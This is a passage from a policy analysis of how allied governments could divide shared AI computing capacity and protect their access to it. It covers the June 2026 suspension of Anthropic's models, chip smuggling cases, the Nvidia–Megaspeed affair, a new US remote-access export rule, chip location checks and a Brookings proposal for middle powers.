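But having few makers also makes a chip shortage harder to end. A higher price brought more rubber from Malaya within months, while a new chip factory takes years to build. Governments might therefore have to keep dividing chips for much longer than the rubber committee divided rubber, and this can go badly when members disagree, as it did in the hides committee. Governments should still pay the market price, as IEA members would for shared oil, so that chipmakers keep investing.

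The biggest advantage chips have over the earlier goods is that partners can share them remotely, without shipping them. Partners can correct a bad allocation the following month, and they can trade dates. For example, the poorer state could use 56,000 chips for six months instead of 28,000 for a year, which might let it finish a large training run sooner. No country can stockpile computing time as it could copper, because unused hours are lost. These advantages apply only if the partners divide time on the machines. If each state takes its chips home, a mistake is almost as hard to reverse as it was with tin.

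For a small group of allies, a sensible rule would combine contribution with a limited allowance for need. The three states could divide 90 percent of the time by cash contribution and keep 10 percent for emergencies, with a small committee to judge claims. That would give the established state the equivalent of 39,600 chips, the newcomer 18,000 and the poorer state 14,400. If the poorer state had a public health emergency, it could receive up to 8,000 more, for a total of 22,400. This is less than the 28,000 it would get under the need rule, but its partners could gain at most 8,000 chips' worth of time by exaggerating their own needs.

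## Can an ally rely on its share?

An agreed share of a machine is worth little if the partner that controls the chips or the software can take it away. Host states and allies using machines abroad fear that the supplier will cut them off, while the supplier fears that its chips, or time on them, will reach a rival, and in 2026 both sides had reason to worry.

### The June order

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The order had not demanded a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable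 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out.

Users in Canada and Japan lost service because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. No ally had done anything to cause it. Axios' *They screwed us* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had called the Treasury Secretary the day before, worried that users could get around the models' safeguards. Administration officials accused Anthropic of not taking the problem seriously. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix the problem, and Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

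Some Americans got access back first. On 26 June the government separately approved Anthropic's reopening of Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported Fable's return worldwide the next day. Foreign users had been without it for 19 days. American chip rules list trusted countries, but this order did not, so treaty allies fared no better than anyone else.

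The interruption was fairly mild because other companies' models still worked and American customers also lost access. Complaints from those customers probably helped to end it, but foreign customers may not have that help next time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If developers build them, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and American customers would have no reason to object.

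### What a supplier can withhold after delivery

Chips in an ally's own data centre would not have kept Fable available, since Anthropic controls the model, but the chips would have kept running. NVIDIA said in August 2025 that its GPUs contain no kill switch, and there is no public evidence that Washington can turn off a chip in another country. It can, however, withhold things that the chips or their users need.

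| What the supplier state stops | When users would notice | What would still work |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a closed model | Within hours | Open models on any available machine |
| Accounts with an American cloud company | Within hours or days | Machines that a local company runs |
| Software updates | Over months | Existing software, with growing security risks |
| Spare parts | Over months or years | Most of the chips |
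| New chips | Over years | The machines already installed |

A country that lost its supply of spare parts could still run most of its chips for several years. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9 percent of its chips a year. At that rate, a country without replacements would still have about two thirds of its chips after four years. It would probably have more, since a restart fixes many faults.

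Cloud accounts are a more immediate weakness, and governments other than the supplier state can exploit it. In July 2025 Microsoft, an American company, suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because the European Union had imposed sanctions on the refiner. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court.

American law also applies to a chip after its sale. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 export rule covers resale and changes of use, even if the current owner took no part in the original purchase. American officials can't enter a data centre in Malaysia to enforce it, but they can refuse to let the owner buy more chips. That is a serious threat to a company that expects to grow, but much less so to a ministry that needs its machines for the next six months.

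### Smuggling cases

Smugglers typically buy servers through a company outside China, give a false name for the final user and ship the machines on to China. Prosecutors in Singapore and the United States have described several cases in detail.

| Case | Goods | Stage when announced |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, early 2025 | Servers worth about $390 million, sent on to Malaysia | Fraud charges against three men |
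| Florida, November 2025 | 400 A100s sent to China, and attempts to send newer chips | Charges against four people |
| Texas, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | Guilty pleas from a company and its owner |
| New York, March 2026 | At least $510 million of servers diverted in a few weeks, out of $2.5 billion sold to one Southeast Asian company | Charges against three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro |

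At $30,000 per chip, $510 million would buy at most 17,000 chips, and fewer once the buyer had paid for the rest of each server. These are only the cases that investigators found, and people outside the trade know little about its total size. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

### The Nvidia affair

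The most prominent suspected case involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. In November 2026 news organisations reported that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who US officials say had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive on 12 November, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026). The board brought him back on 23 November, according to Occhino's *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (2026).

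The government released its new export rule between those two dates. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may well have sped up the rule, but it probably isn't the reason the rule exists, since the rule is 132 pages long and came out within four days of the resignation. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had also described it as long-awaited before its release. In its announcement, BIS (2026) attributed the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council and did not mention NVIDIA.

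On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting NVIDIA's chips into China, which he had long denied. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that he had learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. NVIDIA later found that Megaspeed did not want some of the chips in its data centres looked into, and stopped selling to it in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

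A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or NVIDIA (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The official's statement deserves some weight, but President Trump had publicly supported Huang, and congressional investigators are still collecting evidence.

The amounts are also unsettled. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion of deals between Megaspeed and NVIDIA, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Another headline from The Information puts the resulting sales to China at more than $7 billion. No court has tested either figure. Sales of $7 billion would be about eight times what NVIDIA earned from licensed H200 sales to China in the quarter to July 2026.

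### Renting chips from China

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could rent GPUs in another country instead of smuggling them. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing time through the cloud was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). At the December hearing, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott named Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand as places where Chinese developers reportedly used American chips this way (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

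The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the site will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. It also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under American arms embargoes, and foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. Significant means more than 12 million TPP in total:

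12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s

or 200 GB300s.

Suppose a Japanese operator has 5,000 GB300s and rents 250 of them to a Chinese company. Those 250 come to 15 million TPP, which puts the site over the limit. An exporter that knows this needs a licence to send any further advanced chips there, even if they are for Japanese customers. The operator therefore has a strong reason to turn the Chinese company away or serve it from a separate site.

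Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together "linked data centers", which share work across a network as if they were one site. Two linked sites that each rent 150 GB300s to Chinese customers are therefore over the limit. Unlinked sites are counted separately, so a Chinese company could rent 190 GB300s from each of ten unrelated operators, 1,900 in total, without any site crossing the limit. It would struggle to train one large model across so many sites, but it could run finished models or do many small experiments.

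A single site under the limit, with 760 H100s, could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days at the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier for European machines. That is slightly more than SK Telecom needed to train A.X K1. The rule should make it much harder for Chinese companies to train leading models abroad, but they could still train respectable ones.

Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", the penalty hosts fear most. Allies may be uncomfortable that a rule meant to stop diversion also lets Washington influence which customers a Japanese or British data centre accepts.

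### Checking chips and customers

NVIDIA's response to smuggling is Fleet Intelligence, software that helps to establish where a chip is. Such a check can work by timing: a server in Singapore sends a message to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. At the speed of light in fibre, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Hainan, in southern China, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so its reply would take at least 20 milliseconds. Each chip also needs a secret key that nobody can copy, or a machine in Singapore could reply in place of one in Shenzhen.

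A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is not in China, but a slow one proves little, because network congestion also causes delays. A disconnected chip sends no reply at all, so officials would know that it was missing but not where it had gone. Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept the software. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act, one of the bills that negotiators added to the defence bill, would have made location checks compulsory for exported chips. Some hosts will suspect that a compulsory channel to an American company could later be used to disable the chips, whatever NVIDIA promises.

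Inspections avoid that problem, and inspectors don't need to count every chip. If 5 percent of a site's chips are missing, a random sample of 100 serial numbers will include at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4 percent

The inspectors have to choose the sample themselves and read each serial number from the chip itself. American prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Super Micro case moved serial-number labels onto thousands of dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Staffing also limits inspections, as BIS had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia in 2025.

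Neither method shows who is using a chip. A GPU in Johor can pass every inspection while a company in Beijing uses it remotely. Only the operator can see who logs in, and even the operator may know only the first company in a chain of resellers. When Senator Andy Kim asked Huang about companies that rent NVIDIA's chips to others, Huang replied that "obviously they're not my customers". The November rule directs data centres and exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers, but the licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows, so a shell company with a convincing owner in Singapore could still pass the checks. The Gulf agreements combine customer checks with controls on physical and remote access, which is sensible because each covers a gap in the others.

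### Contracts, local operators and spare suppliers

An ally can reserve capacity by contract and require compensation if the operator gives that capacity to someone else. This protects the ally if a cloud company finds a customer willing to pay more. It gives little protection from the supplier state, because contracts usually excuse a company that stops service on government orders. Even if compensation were paid, services such as hospital software would still lack the computing power they need to run.

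A promise between governments would be more useful, particularly one to give notice. Anthropic's foreign users got no notice in June, while the November rule gives existing data centres 90 days. If a supplier state promised allies 90 days' notice except in narrowly defined emergencies, a ministry would have time to move its work to another model or site. The supplier could still break the promise, but that would mean breaking a commitment to a government as well as upsetting a company's customers.

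Using a local operator removes the risk that an American cloud company will close an ally's accounts, but it makes it harder for Washington to check the operator's customers. As a compromise, a local company could run the machines while outside auditors trusted by both governments check its customer records. The ally would keep control of the accounts, and Washington would learn of any suspicious customer, though probably some weeks late.

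A second supplier helps protect an ally against a company's failure or favouritism, which was a reasonable concern while NVIDIA had no permanent chief executive. It helps less against the US government, because AMD and Google, which also make accelerators, are American too. The November rule also kept Washington's worldwide control over advanced chips made with American technology. Huawei is outside American control, but it can't meet demand even in China, and buying from it would make the ally dependent on Beijing instead.

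Open models are the cheapest protection against losing access. A ministry that had kept a tested copy of one on machines it controlled could have switched to it on the night of 12 June. The copy would have been somewhat weaker than Fable, but nobody could have withdrawn it.

### What allies could withhold in return

Washington's partners also control things the United States needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and the machines' mirrors come from Zeiss in Germany. Taiwan has TSMC, South Korea has SK Hynix and Samsung, and Japanese firms supply many of the essential chemicals and wafers.

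These forms of leverage differ in how quickly they would work. If the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines, American chip supply would barely change at first, because existing factories would keep producing. If South Korea held back memory, NVIDIA would run short within months. But SK Hynix and Samsung would lose their best customer, and South Korea relies on American troops for its defence. American export rules also cover some foreign-made chipmaking equipment that contains American technology. A threat to cut off supplies is therefore credible mainly as a response to something drastic, such as a general ban on chip sales to allies, and not to losing one model for 19 days.

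Japan tried this kind of pressure on South Korea in 2019. During a dispute over wartime labour, it tightened controls on exports of three chemicals used to make chips and screens. South Korean manufacturers kept their factories running, found other suppliers and began making more of the chemicals at home. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, but it had weakened its advantage by using it. American companies would surely respond to a memory embargo in the same way, even if replacing SK Hynix took them years.

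The countries with the most to fear mostly lack these advantages. Estonia and the Philippines have no lithography machines or memory chips to withhold. They would have to rely on partners who might prefer to make their own deals with Washington.

### The Brookings plan for middle powers

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and similar countries should deal with this weakness together. It treats the June order as proof that the risk is real. No such country can match the United States or China in every part of AI, so Brookings instead proposes "modular sovereignty," in which they would share what needs scale, such as large training runs and computing sites, while each country kept control of how it used the results. The aim is to have enough alternatives that losing one supplier does not force a government to give way.

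Brookings would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and factories, where buyers care about who runs a system and under which country's law. Governments would commit in advance to buy from one another's companies, which would give those companies revenue to borrow against. The group would also buy accelerators jointly, keep some in reserve, and support chipmakers such as Samsung and Japan's Rapidus, while still buying from American companies. Brookings thinks the members should make their hold on memory and lithography more visible but not use it as a threat, since that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid.

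Brookings estimates that the plan needs several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most likely European and national sources can provide only tens of billions. American opposition is also an obstacle. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter, which the department may never have sent. The draft warned that signing the Pax Silica declaration was incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with those of the United States. Its immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a group of Europeans, Japanese and South Koreans.

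The most serious objection is that a country can host its own chips and still depend on the United States. Brookings concedes this about its best example, Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and factories. Noetra's investors are Japanese companies and organisations, and its data will come from Japanese industry, but it plans to use about 27,500 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, and the US government could block replacements or additional chips.

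Some kinds of dependence are much easier to live with than others. A Japanese factory that relied on Fable lost access to it overnight. If Washington stopped supplying Noetra, the project would still have at least 18,000 working chips after four years, assuming they failed no faster than Meta's H100s. The chips would be old, and Noetra would have fallen well behind its American competitors. But its models would still be running, and Japan would have had four years to negotiate or find another supplier.
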